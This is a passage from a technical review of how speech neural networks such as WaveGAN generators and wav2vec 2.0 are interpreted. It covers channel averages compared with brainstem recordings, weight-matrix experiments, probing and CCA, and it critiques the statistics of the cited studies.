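In a January 2022 preprint of the study, Beguš and colleagues located the peaks without taking absolute values. Relative to the sound, the Spanish-trained networks then peaked earlier than the English-trained ones, which they acknowledged was the opposite of the direction in the brain. After correction, the generator differed in vibrations 3, 4 and 6, by 0.8 to 1.7 milliseconds. The discriminator differed in six of the first seven vibrations, by 0.7 to 2.0 milliseconds.

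The published paper mentions this reversal and treats the differences as robust because they remain significant. This is evidence that the two sets of networks differ in some way, but not that they differ in the same way as the listeners, since that depends on how one defines a peak.

The shape of the vowel's waveform may explain the reported effects. In an [a], F1 is near 700 Hz, so the waveform rises and falls several times within each vibration of the vocal folds, and a high peak is about 0.7 milliseconds from the neighbouring trough. Taking absolute values can therefore shift the measured peak of the sound by about the size of the reported effects, without moving the peak in the layer. Recording equipment can also invert a waveform, so a difference in polarity between the two corpora could look like an effect of language.

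Beguš and colleagues used absolute values because of the generator's ReLU, and they say that this also reduces the effect of different recording conditions. A more complete solution would be to present every sound to the discriminator with its waveform both upright and inverted, and average the two responses, as in the human experiment. Any remaining difference could not depend on the polarity of the test sounds.

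### Two readings of the language effect

Beguš and colleagues offer a cautious and a stronger interpretation. In the cautious one, exposure to a language changes peak timing in similar ways in the brain stem and in convolutional layers, but the causes may differ. For example, voice onset time might explain the effect in the brain, while the networks might differ because they represent vowels differently. In the stronger one, voice onset time is the cause in both. They argue for this on the grounds that neither the listeners nor the networks differed in their response to the burst, but both differed after it.

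The stronger interpretation would predict a difference at the start of the voice, but the tests on fitted outputs found none there. One could test it further using vowels with no consonant before them. If the delays still differed between English- and Spanish-trained networks, voice onset time would not be needed to explain the difference.

Even the cautious interpretation assumes that the networks differ because of the language they were trained on. The corpora also differ in recording conditions, number of speakers and mix of consonants. [p] is about twice as common as [b] in the Spanish data but less common than [b] in the English data. Beguš and colleagues deliberately kept these natural proportions, as a child would hear them, and doubt that they affect how the networks represent voicing.

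Four training runs are also too few to separate an effect of language from chance differences between runs. The regression treats hundreds of vibrations as separate observations, but they come from only two networks of each type per language. Even if language had no effect, both English networks would peak earlier than both Spanish ones, or both later, a third of the time. For vibration 1, for example, the second pair of generators showed a significant difference of 1.2 milliseconds, but the average over both pairs is 0.4, so the first pair must have differed by about 0.4 milliseconds in the opposite direction.

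Training ten networks per language would give a much better test. Training several English networks on different groups of speakers would also help, by showing how much their delays differ when the language is the same.

Beguš and colleagues argue that the signals are so similar overall that the more specific similarities are probably real too. But one would expect the overall similarity if both signals followed the pulses of the same vowel, so it lends little support to a difference of less than a millisecond between languages. The human difference is clear when one measures the peak directly, but Beguš and colleagues found it only in some time windows when they fitted a GAMM to the brain recordings.

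### Larger speech models and the cortex

Most recent comparisons use large models trained on hundreds or thousands of hours of speech, and predict brain responses by regression. Many of these models, such as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, are self-supervised and learn by identifying hidden stretches of a recording from the surrounding sound. Convolutional layers process the waveform first, then transformer layers can combine information from distant parts of the recording.

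In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023) compared five speech models with responses to 599 English sentences. They measured how much better each layer predicted the responses than a linear model based on the spectrogram, loudness, pitch and phonetic features. HuBERT's best layer explained 40% more variance than this baseline for the auditory nerve and 76% more for the midbrain. Its convolutional layers and first four transformer layers were the best predictors for these two regions. In the part of the cortex that responds most to speech, the tenth of twelve transformer layers was best, with a gain of 23%. In the primary auditory cortex, no layer was significantly better than the baseline.

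This supports the idea that early layers correspond to early stages of hearing, but the evidence is weakest for the stages closest to the cABR. Li and colleagues recorded cortical responses with electrodes on the brains of nine patients, but they used a computer simulation for the nerve and midbrain responses. The simulation calculates these responses from the sound, so a layer that preserves acoustic detail should predict them well.

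In *Training neural networks to recognize speech increased their correspondence*, Thompson, Bengio and colleagues used brain scans that covered both the cortex and the auditory pathway below it. Training brought their convolutional networks closer to the brain responses, but the researchers found no shared hierarchy of acoustic features. The agreement between early layers and the early stages of hearing may therefore depend on the model or on how researchers measure the brain.

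Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing*, used scalp recordings from twenty people who listened to speech in noise while watching videos. The researchers estimated which part of the brain response followed the loudness of the sound and which part followed the words. Early layers of the model AV-HuBERT were more similar to the loudness part, and deeper layers to the word part. The researchers calculated both parts by applying fitted weights to the loudness curve or the word timings, so a layer's similarity to either part may partly show that the layer encodes loudness or words. They also kept only frequencies from 1 to 10 Hz, far below the vibrations visible in the cABR.

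How much of the match between models and brains comes from simple properties of speech? Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, addressed this with recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They predicted the activity at 1,268 electrodes from layers of HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper, from a set of interpretable features, and from both together. The variance that the two sources share is then

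$$R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_{\text{model}} + R^2_{\text{features}} - R^2_{\text{both}}$$

For instance, if a layer explains 10% of the variance, the features explain 12%, and the two together explain 13%, then the layer and the features share 9%, which is nine tenths of what the layer explains.

This proportion was over 95% in the earliest layers and still above 75% in the last. The features were both acoustic (the spectrogram and its changes over time) and linguistic (phonemes, grammar and word meaning). The spectrogram's share was largest in early layers, while the phonetic and semantic shares grew with depth.

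Another study, *Do self-supervised speech and language models extract similar representations as human brain?*, gives context more weight. Context that wav2vec 2.0 shared with the language model GPT-2 accounted for most of the explained variance in the auditory cortex, more than acoustic and phonetic features did. Both results can be true because Shimizu and colleagues' features describe words partly in the context of the preceding three seconds, and several sources can predict the same variance.

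One could also apply Shimizu and colleagues' method to the cABR, predicting the brain response first from the local energy of the syllable, then from the channel average in Conv1, and finally from both. If adding the channel average did not improve the prediction, the resemblance between the layer and the brain stem would come from the sound that both received.

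## Statistics of the weights that feed the convolutional layers

Channel averages describe a layer's activity during one sound, whereas the weights of a trained generator are the same for every sound. In the fully connected layer, each latent variable has its own weight matrix of 1,024 channels by 16 time steps, the same form as a feature map. The layer multiplies each matrix by the value of its variable, then adds up the results and a matrix of constants. A researcher can therefore average a weight matrix over channels and plot the result over time without generating any sound.

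### The size of the weights over time

Weights can be positive or negative, and the two would cancel in an ordinary average. Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš therefore average their absolute values. For latent variable $i$ and time step $t$, this gives

$$a_i(t) = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{c=1}^{1024}\bigl|W_i[c,t]\bigr|$$

The mean of $a_i(t)$ over all 16 time steps then summarises the whole matrix in one number.

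A ciwGAN was trained for 45,000 steps on 5,803 recordings of nine words from TIMIT. Its input consisted of nine codes and 91 noise variables. Every code had a larger average weight than any noise variable, and the weights were largest in the early time steps. Each training recording had the word in roughly the first half of the file and silence after it, so the large weights coincide with the word.

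Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš had predicted larger weights for the codes than for the noise variables, because training rewards the generator when the Q-network recovers the code from the sound. If all weights were the same size, the noise variables together would mask the code's effect, just as they mask the effect of any single variable within its training range.

Some of the difference may be unrelated to distinguishing words. Exactly one code is on in every training sound, so subtracting any matrix from the constants and adding it to all nine code matrices would not change the sounds. The code matrices may therefore contain features that all nine words share, such as sound at the start of the file and silence at the end. Subtracting the average of the nine code matrices from each one would leave only the differences between words.

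*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) uses weight size similarly for image generators. The first layer of such a generator computes $y = Az + b$. Moving the latent variables a distance $\alpha$ in the direction $n$ changes $y$ by $\alpha An$, whatever the starting image. Shen and Zhou looked for the unit vectors $n$ that maximize $\lVert An\rVert^2$, which are the eigenvectors of $A^TA$ with the largest eigenvalues. If $n$ changes only one latent variable, $\lVert An\rVert^2$ is the sum of that variable's squared weights, so the average absolute weight is closely related to their measure.

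Without labels, this method found a direction that turned generated faces almost as effectively as one learned from labelled examples (a change in pose score of 0.51, compared with 0.53). It found no direction for eyeglasses, and Shen and Zhou attribute this to the small change that glasses make to an image. Large weights thus indicate a large effect on the next layer, but a property with small weights may still matter to a viewer or listener. The short burst of a [p] could be such a property in speech.

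### Weights as input to the convolutional layers

A weight matrix has the same shape as the feature map that the convolutional layers normally receive, so it can replace the map as their input. In the original WaveGAN, Donahue and colleagues apply ReLU to this map. The network that Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš used omits this step, so they could pass the weights to the convolutional layers unchanged, including the negative ones.

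Each of the nine code matrices produced a different word from the training data, according to the researchers' own transcription. None of the nine noise variables with the largest average weights produced a recognisable word. The result for the codes is close to that of switching on a code and setting all noise variables to zero, but it also shows that the code's own weights are enough to produce the word, without the constants.

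The result for the noise variables is harder to interpret because their weights never reach the convolutional layers alone in training. A noise variable is also negative half the time, and reversing the sign of its matrix would produce a different sound. A noise variable could therefore change the voice or the vowel of a word in normal operation even if its matrix alone produces only noise.

### Columns that produce vowels

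Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš next divided the code matrices into columns. Each column holds the 1,024 weights for one time step, or 64 milliseconds of sound. They passed single columns through the convolutional layers and kept those that produced only a vowel. Three of the nine words have two syllables, so this gave 12 vowel columns.

They then correlated the weights of every pair of columns. Columns for high vowels, which speakers make with the tongue close to the roof of the mouth, tended to correlate with each other across words but not with columns for low vowels. The main exception was the last vowel of "carry", whose sound also differed from the other high vowels. They found broadly the same groups when they instead correlated the frequency content of the 12 generated vowels.

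The training objective does not require this similarity. Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš point out that the Q-network's task could even favour giving each word distinct weights, since that might make the words easier to tell apart. Their result suggests that the generator reuses similar weights for similar vowels. However, their sample is small (12 columns from one network), and they did not test whether the two sets of correlations agree more than expected by chance. Columns from the same time step may also correlate because of features that all the words share. Subtracting the average code matrix before the comparison would remove this effect.

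### Copied columns and the [s]

Placing three copies of a vowel's column side by side did not just produce a longer vowel, as it should have if the column stood for that vowel alone. Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš tried this with each of two columns, one for the last vowel of "greasy" and one for the vowel of "suit", and both outputs began with an [s]. They then tried all eight three-column sequences of these two columns, and each produced an [s] followed by a vowel.

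They conclude that the columns behave like units that can be recombined with predictable results. But the vowel follows an [s] in both words, so each column may carry a trace of that [s]. Adding columns from vowels with no [s] nearby would better test whether columns are interchangeable. In any case, a column that by itself produces only a vowel also contains other information.

The architecture helps explain why the [s] was inaudible in the single columns. One column can influence up to 8,185 audio samples, about eight times the 1,024 it corresponds to. When a map has only one column, WaveGAN's layers return only 1,024 samples and cut off everything the column would have added before and after them. With three columns, the output is three times as long and keeps more of each column's influence.

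The ends of the map must also help the sound change over time. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so an endless row of identical columns would produce a sound that repeats every 1,024 samples and could not start with [s] and end with a vowel. But the layers add zeros at the ends of a real map. *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs* (2020) shows that this padding gives convolutional image generators information about position.

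To find out which channels carry the [s], Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš took the map with three copies of the "greasy" column and divided its channels into 16 groups of 64. They then kept one group at a time and set the rest to zero. One group still produced both the [s] and the vowel, another produced only [s]-like noise, and another only a vowel. The two sounds are therefore partly separable by channel, although they share a column. Averaging over all 1,024 channels would hide this division.

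### What an intervention adds to an average

Averaging a layer's channels can show that its activity correlates with a property of the sound. For example, Schenck and Beguš found that F0 in the averaged layers of their Mandarin generator correlated with F0 in the output at 0.26 for Conv4 and 0.078 for Conv3. These correlations do not show whether changing either layer would change the pitch, but feeding selected weights into the convolutional layers shows what those weights can produce.

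In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for feature maps in image generators that were active where the image contained a certain object. They then set groups of these maps to zero, or to a fixed value, and measured how much of the object disappeared or appeared. Switching off 20 of a layer's 512 maps removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer. Switching on 20 maps for doors added doors to buildings, but never to the sky. The same activity in these maps can therefore have different effects depending on what surrounds it.

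Bau and colleagues also removed 20 maps that they had linked to visual flaws, which lowered a measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.2 to 27.1. Removing 20 random maps left the measure unchanged. A similar control for the vowel columns would shuffle a column's weights among the channels. If the shuffled column still produced a vowel, the convolutional layers would be responsible for the vowel, and the particular weights would matter little.

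The experiments with columns show that certain weights are sufficient to produce a vowel, but not that they are necessary. Testing necessity would require setting the column to zero within the matrix for the whole word and checking whether the vowel disappears. It might not, because neighbouring columns influence the same stretch of sound.

Unlike averages, interventions can put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle. They found such departures from the network's normal states with three common intervention methods. Some departures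 are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive, and the result can then seem to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason.

Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš note that no setting of the latent variables could produce feature maps with copied columns. The resulting [s] shows how the convolutional layers respond to these maps, which may differ from how the network forms an [s] in an ordinary word.

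### Random maps and a layer with eight channels

Ferenc Šegedin extended this approach by replacing the fully connected layer's output with random numbers to find out which sound patterns the convolutional layers can produce without the fixed word shapes that the fully connected layer supplies.

The experiment used two training sets of synthetic speech, each with 300 recordings of six words. One set contained "scope", "gasp", "expect", "sticks", "whisky" and "past", in which [s] never comes directly before a vowel. The other set replaced the last three words with "bossy", "sap" and "six", in which it does. Ferenc Šegedin trained two ciwGANs on each set, one with the usual 1,024 channels in the first feature map and one with only eight.

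All four networks produced recognisable speech from latent variables. With random maps, the 1,024-channel networks produced nearly identical sounds with almost no speech, while the eight-channel networks produced varied sequences with [s] sounds and vowels clearly visible in the spectrogram.

Ferenc Šegedin suggests that random maps resemble the maps used in training more closely when there are fewer channels. This effect could be large because the fully connected layer takes only 100 latent variables as input, so its output can vary in at most 100 independent directions. A map with 1,024 channels has 16,384 values, so if the random values centre on zero, only about 100/16,384, or 0.6%, of their variation falls along directions the layer can use. With eight channels, the map has 128 values, and the share can be as high as 100/128, or 78%.

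Fewer channels do not always make a network easier to interpret. In *Evaluating Wasserstein GAN Discriminators as Models of Well-Formedness judgments* (2025), Ferenc Šegedin narrowed the last convolutional layer of a discriminator. The training words had two vowels, which were always the same in one condition and always different in the other. After training on matching vowels, the discriminator with 1,024 channels scored new words with matching vowels 3.04 points higher on average than other words. The difference was 2.36 with 32 channels, 1.74 with eight, and 0.66 with two, which was no longer significant. No single feature detected whether the vowels matched, regardless of the layer's width.

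### Whether the fully connected layer plays a part

For the eight-channel generators, Ferenc Šegedin measured the time from the end of each [s] to the first vocal fold vibration of the next vowel. A network that avoids placing an [s] directly before a vowel should leave a longer gap. There were 200 sounds for each network and each type of input. A regression then estimated the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \beta_0 + 0.021\,T - 0.0003\,R - 0.0076\,TR$$

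where $T$ is 1 for the network trained without [s] before vowels and $R$ is 1 for random maps. The effect of training was 0.021 (standard error 0.004), or 21 milliseconds if the unit is seconds. The last term is the interaction, which measures how much this effect changes when random maps replace the fully connected layer's output. It was not significant (standard error 0.006, p = 0.177).

Ferenc Šegedin concludes that the convolutional layers account for the pattern and that random maps show it equally, but the estimates are less clear. For random maps, the effect of training is 0.021 − 0.0076 = 0.0134, about a third smaller than for ordinary outputs. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −0.019 to 0.004, so bypassing the fully connected layer could do anything from removing nine tenths of the effect to making it slightly larger.

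A p-value cannot settle this, because its calculation assumes that there is no interaction. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends choosing the smallest difference that would matter and testing whether the data rule out anything larger. If losing a quarter of the effect (about 0.005) would matter, these data fail the test because they are compatible with much larger losses.

Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, suggests using a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When an interaction would consist of one condition weakening an effect, Dienes takes the full effect as the interaction's largest plausible size. Here, that means bypassing the fully connected layer could reduce the effect of training by between 0 and 0.021. If all values in that range are equally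 plausible beforehand, the data are about 1.5 times as likely with an interaction as without one. Dienes treats a Bayes factor between one third and 3 as weak evidence, so the experiment hardly favours either hypothesis.

Stronger evidence against an interaction would show that the trained convolutional layers can follow the restriction by themselves, but they would still have learned it from the fully connected layer's maps. The result might also not apply to ordinary generators, whose convolutional layers produced almost no speech from random maps.

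The evidence for an effect of training comes from one eight-channel network per word set. Chance differences between training runs could therefore account for part of the effect, as with the English and Spanish networks in the brain stem comparison.

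## The convolutional layers of wav2vec

Beguš and Zhou acknowledge that GANs like those in the experiments so far are rare in practical speech technology. They suggest trying channel averages next on wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised model that speech recognisers can be built on.

### Training on hidden stretches of speech

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, combined two networks. Seven convolutional layers with 512 channels each turn the waveform into about 50 frames per second, and a transformer then relates each frame to all the others. Training hides about half of the frames from the transformer, in stretches of 0.3 seconds on average. For each hidden frame, the model has to pick the correct candidate out of 101. The other 100 come from other hidden positions in the same recording. The loss for position $t$ is

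$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(c_t,\,q_t)/\kappa}}{\sum_{\tilde q} e^{\mathrm{sim}(c_t,\,\tilde q)/\kappa}}$$

where $c_t$ is the transformer's output, $q_t$ the correct candidate, sim their cosine similarity and $\kappa$ a constant of 0.1. The sum runs over all 101 candidates, so the loss falls as the output moves closer to the correct one than to the rest. The candidates are simplified versions of the frames, each built from two entries in learned lists of 320. They all share the same speaker and background noise, which are therefore of little help in choosing between them.

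Baevski and colleagues then made a speech recogniser by training the model further on transcribed speech, leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. When the model had first been trained on 53,200 hours of unlabelled recordings, ten minutes of transcribed speech were enough to reach word error rates of 4.8% on clean recordings and 8.2% on more difficult ones.

### From 16,000 samples to 50 frames

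The seven layers have strides of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and filters of 10, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 weights. Dividing 16,000 by the strides one after another gives each layer's sampling rate, and half of that is its Nyquist limit. The stretch of sound behind a single value grows from layer to layer as

$$r_L = r_{L-1} + (k_L-1)\,s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{L-1}$$

where $k$ is the filter length, $s$ the stride and $r_1$ = 10 samples.

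| Layer | Points per second | Nyquist limit | Points per cycle at 200 Hz | Sound behind one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 3,200 | 1,600 Hz | 16 | 0.6 ms |
| Conv2 | 1,600 | 800 Hz | 8 | 1.25 ms |
| Conv3 | 800 | 400 Hz | 4 | 2.5 ms |
| Conv4 | 400 | 200 Hz | 2 | 5 ms |
| Conv5 | 200 | 100 Hz | 1 | 10 ms |
| Conv6 | 100 | 50 Hz | 0.5 | 15 ms |
| Conv7 | 50 | 25 Hz | 0.25 | 25 ms |

Conv3 is the last layer that can reliably carry a 200 Hz voice as an oscillation. Conv4 has two points per cycle, which may fall on the peak and the trough, but may also both fall where the wave crosses zero, giving a flat series. Conv5 has one point per cycle, always at the same place in the cycle, so a steady 200 Hz wave becomes a constant.

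A frequency slightly off that value instead appears as a lower one, an effect known as aliasing. At 200 points per second, a 210 Hz wave looks like a 10 Hz wave. Cosme-Clifford (2026), in *Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models*, measured this effect in EnCodec, DAC and Stable Audio, three encoders with strided convolutions. The test sounds contained known frequencies, and 31–35% of these shared a peak with another frequency in the encoder's output. Across 643 sounds, this share correlated at about 0.99 with a prediction based only on the strides and the input frequencies.

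The study did not cover wav2vec 2.0, but that encoder also downsamples with strides and has no built-in filter to remove high frequencies first. A slow wave in the Conv5 average could therefore be the voice pitch aliased to a lower frequency instead of the acoustic envelope. Raising the pitch of the recording from 210 to 215 Hz would distinguish the two, because an aliased wave would rise from 10 to 15 Hz while the envelope stayed the same.

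Cosme-Clifford concludes that frequencies folded onto each other become indistinguishable, which is true only of the rhythm within one channel. Each channel filters the sound differently before downsampling, so two frequencies that end up at the same rate can still activate different channels.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Most researchers who study these layers use methods that weight the channels. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two sets of measurements taken at the same moments, for example a layer's 512 channel values $x$ and a set of acoustic measurements $y$. It looks for one weighted sum of each that correlate as highly as possible:

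$$(v_1,w_1)=\arg\max_{v,w}\ \mathrm{corr}(v^\top x,\;w^\top y)$$

It then looks for further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so obtains a list of correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$ The plain version of the method averages them. Projection-weighted CCA calculates

$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

where the weight $\alpha_i$ is larger for directions that account for more of the data. This reduces the influence of chance correlations in minor directions.

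The channel average is also a weighted sum, with every weight fixed at $1/n$. For two channels with the values [0, 2, 0, 2] and [2, 0, 2, 0], the average is constant at 1. CCA could assign the weights 1 and −1, which give [−2, 2, −2, 2] and keep the rhythm. On the same data, the best weighted sum correlates with a property at least as well as the average does.

Freely chosen weights can also fit a series by chance. With 1,000 frames of pure noise, weights for 512 channels would on average explain about 51% of the variance of any series, a correlation of 0.7. With 150,000 independent frames, they would explain only 0.3%.

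Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, compared each layer of wav2vec 2.0 with filterbank features, using about 150,000 frames from LibriSpeech. Filterbank features are a standard input for speech recognisers and give the strength of the sound in each of 80 frequency bands. Similarity to these features rose through the first few layers. In the larger versions of the model, it was above 0.75 from Conv4 to the second transformer layer. Pasad and colleagues infer that the convolutional layers learn to compute something much like filterbank features, and suggest that the model could take those as its input.

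The rise fits the sampling rates. At Conv4, the vibrations of many voices reach the Nyquist limit, so from there on a layer has to encode the strength of a frequency without oscillating at it. However, the comparison method may also contribute to the rise. Pasad and colleagues took moving averages of the faster layers to match the slower filterbank features, which removes most of the oscillation in those layers. A low similarity in Conv1 therefore doesn't mean that Conv1 lacks the information.

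This kind of analysis does not seem to require self-supervised training. In *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor*, Vieting, Schlüter and Ney (2023) trained the convolutional layers from scratch as part of a supervised recogniser. The first-layer filters responded to frequencies in much the same way as the pretrained model's. The recogniser also worked about as well with filterbank features as with the convolutional layers.

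### Pure tones

Choi and Yeo (2022), in *Opening the Black Box of wav2vec Feature Encoder*, replaced speech with sums of sine waves so that they knew exactly which frequencies each sound contained. They found information about fundamental frequency in the output of the last convolutional layer, even though fundamental frequency is far above that layer's limit of 25 Hz. They also described the represented frequencies as spread evenly over the scale in hertz, whereas human hearing resolves low frequencies more finely. When Vieting and colleagues fed single sine waves into the convolutional layers, the spread looked less even.

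The choice of tones matters in such a test. Between 100 and 500 Hz, Choi and Yeo used tones at multiples of 50 Hz, and consecutive frames start 320 samples apart. A 200 Hz wave repeats every 80 samples, so each frame starts exactly four cycles after the last and covers an identical piece of waveform. Any network with these strides, trained or not, must then produce identical frames. With a 210 Hz tone, each frame starts at a different point in the cycle. If the frames still came out alike, the network would have learned to ignore the phase.

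### Probing for front and back vowels

Probes also weight the channels, in this case to predict a known property while the network stays fixed. For activations $a$ and labels $y$, training finds the probe $g$ that minimises the total error

$$\sum_i \mathrm{loss}\bigl(g(a_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

and the researcher then tests it on new examples. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, $g(a) = w^\top a + b$. Other probes add a hidden layer or allow curved boundaries between classes.

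In *What all do audio transformer models hear?*, an early study of all seven convolutional layers, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2021) averaged each channel over time and trained probes with hidden layers to predict mean pitch, duration and other properties of the recording. Predictions improved steadily with depth for every type of property. They did not find that some layers specialized in simple properties and others in complex ones.

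De Cristofaro, Vitale and Vietti (2025), in *Evaluating the Representation of Vowels in Wav2Vec Feature Extractor*, tested only the distinction between front and back vowels. Speakers make front vowels, as in "see", with the tongue further forward than back vowels, as in "two". They took nine vowels from TIMIT and kept examples lasting between 1,500 and 2,000 samples, or roughly a tenth of a second. This left 1,736 front and 946 back vowels, which they padded to equal length. They used a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 53 languages and fine-tuned to recognise phonemes.

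For each layer, they trained support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest-margin boundary, and used the search to select either a straight or a curved boundary. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on MFCCs, 13 numbers that summarise the broad shape of the spectrum.

| Input to the classifier | Number in the study | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | layer 0 | 68.0% |
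| Conv2 | layer 1 | 87.9% |
| Conv3 | layer 2 | 92.2% |
| Conv4 | layer 3 | 93.3% |
| Conv5 | layer 4 | 93.9% |
| Conv6 | layer 5 | 95.7% |
| Conv7 | layer 6 | 94.8% |
| MFCCs | – | 93.1% |
| MFCCs, F1 and F2 | – | 93.3% |

Always answering "front" would be correct about 65% of the time, so Conv1 is barely better than that. The peak at layer 5 (Conv6) is less certain than the rise before it. All nine accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 537, a fifth of the vowels, which suggests a test set of that size. Conv6 would then have classified 514 vowels correctly and Conv7 509, a difference that could easily be chance. Conv6's lead over MFCCs is 14 vowels, a little under two standard errors if the errors are independent, and the comparison favors Conv6 because it is the best of seven layers.

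De Cristofaro and colleagues conclude that the layers progressively refine the vowels. This refinement makes the information easier for this type of classifier to use, but it can't add information, because each convolutional layer computes its values only from the layer before it. In early layers, the activations still follow the vibrations of the voice, so the same vowel gives different values at a given time point if it starts a few milliseconds later. Later layers have largely lost those vibrations, which makes two examples of a vowel easier to compare.

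De Cristofaro and colleagues also used scikit-learn to estimate the mutual information between MFCCs and the activations. It was highest in Conv2 (0.104) and lowest in Conv6 (0.008), which they take as a sign that early layers resemble spectral features and later ones are more abstract. Pasad and colleagues' CCA results suggest the opposite, since similarity to filterbank features rises with depth. The two studies differ in both models and measures. The scikit-learn estimator relates one activation at a time to the target, whereas CCA combines all channels. Both results would make sense if the spectral information were spread over more channels the deeper the layer.

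### Controls for what the probe learns

A sufficiently powerful probe could recognise vowels in the raw waveform, but this would not show that front and back vowels are already separated there. A probe's high accuracy on a convolutional layer may likewise come from the probe's own computation.

Control tasks address this problem. The researcher gives the probe the same activations but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones that stay consistent between training and test, then calculates

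$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A control task could divide the nine vowels into two groups that mix front and back. There are 126 ways to choose four vowels out of nine, and only one gives the four front vowels. If the classifier learned the other 125 divisions almost as well as the front-back division, the layer would merely keep the nine vowels distinct, and the classifier would do the grouping. If it learned them much less well, this would be evidence that the layer arranges vowels by frontness. This control matters most for the classifiers with curved boundaries, since they can fit many arbitrary groupings.

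Training a probe on random labels tests how much the probe itself can learn. Comparing a network with an untrained copy, as Chrupała and colleagues did for speech networks, tests how much the architecture provides. Shah and colleagues used random vectors as their baseline, which is a weaker test than either. A random vector contains no information about the recording, so beating it shows only that the activations contain some.

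Another precaution is to repeat the analysis with a simpler probe. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) did this for the transformer layers of HuBERT in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*. Their main probe, which had a hidden layer of 256 units, recognised phonemes best from the fifth layer in an early stage of training and from the ninth in a later one. The best layers were the same with a linear probe, so the shift does not depend on the main probe's hidden layer. However, a linear probe with hundreds of inputs can also learn some arbitrary labels.

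### Pitch at 50 frames per second

Tanibata and colleagues trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and probed each transformer layer at many points during training. To predict F0, they used recordings of 20 speakers with reference values from a laryngograph, a device that registers vocal fold vibration at the throat. They tested the probe on six speakers it had not been trained on. At the end of training, the probe explained 92% of the variance in F0 in the first transformer layer of wav2vec 2.0, the best layer, and between 68% and 77% in the middle layers.

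Like the pooled correlations for the GANs, the 92% partly reflects differences between high and low voices. Tanibata and colleagues therefore added a task that removes these differences, in which the probe had to decide whether a frame's pitch was above or below the speaker's median. The probe's F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses, was about 0.86, compared with roughly 0.5 for guessing.

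Each frame summarises 25 milliseconds of sound, or five cycles at 200 Hz, and can encode the length of those cycles as a pattern across channels, even though 50 frames per second are too few to follow the vibrations of a voice. A probe can detect this pattern, but averaging the channels may cancel it out.

The pitch task also required little learning. After 100 training steps, the best layer scored 0.74 for relative pitch, whereas phoneme identification in wav2vec 2.0 rose from 0.18 to 0.83 over training. This suggests that the architecture makes pitch fairly easy to read from the start, and that training contributes much more to phoneme identification.

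Other work from 2026 also concentrates on the transformer. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) uses linear probes to study a feature of African American English, and *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?* (2026) applies projection-weighted CCA to a model that assesses the speech of cancer patients. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) uses CCA to compare wav2vec 2.0 with features of vocal expression. The similarity had a turning point in the middle of the pretrained model, but kept falling towards the output after fine-tuning for speech recognition.

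### What a channel average could add

No published study appears to have applied channel averages to wav2vec 2.0 or its successors. Unlike a probe, the method would need no phoneme boundaries or pitch measurements. It would also show when a layer is active, whereas a probe usually gives one score per layer. It could therefore draw attention to an event that nobody had thought to label.

Beguš and Zhou also propose using the technique to find layers that fail to encode a contrast between speech sounds. A probe with suitable controls is better at this, because differences between channels can cancel in the average.

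A weighted sum of channels found by a linear probe or CCA can be plotted over time like an average, but its weights depend on labels or reference features. Principal component analysis needs neither. It would give the channels [0, 2, 0, 2] and [2, 0, 2, 0] opposite signs, preserving the alternation that their average loses. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) correlates principal components of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM with properties such as pitch. Most properties had their highest correlations within the first ten layers. Calculating principal components for Conv1 to Conv7 would give time series to compare with the channel averages.

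Anyone who tries this will have to choose the version of wav2vec 2.0 with care. In the version trained on 53,200 hours, each convolution is followed by layer normalization, which turns the value $a_c(t)$ of channel $c$ into

$$g_c\,\frac{a_c(t)-m(t)}{s(t)} + b_c$$

Here $m(t)$ is the average over channels at time $t$, $s(t)$ is their standard deviation, and $g_c$ and $b_c$ are learned constants. The operation subtracts $m(t)$, which is the quantity that Beguš and Zhou plot. It also divides out the overall strength of the activity, so the result is the same if every channel doubles its distance from the average. The nonlinear function that follows can make the average vary again, but mainly with how activity is distributed over the channels. The acoustic envelope, the property that channel averages showed most consistently in the GANs, could be faint or absent for this reason alone.

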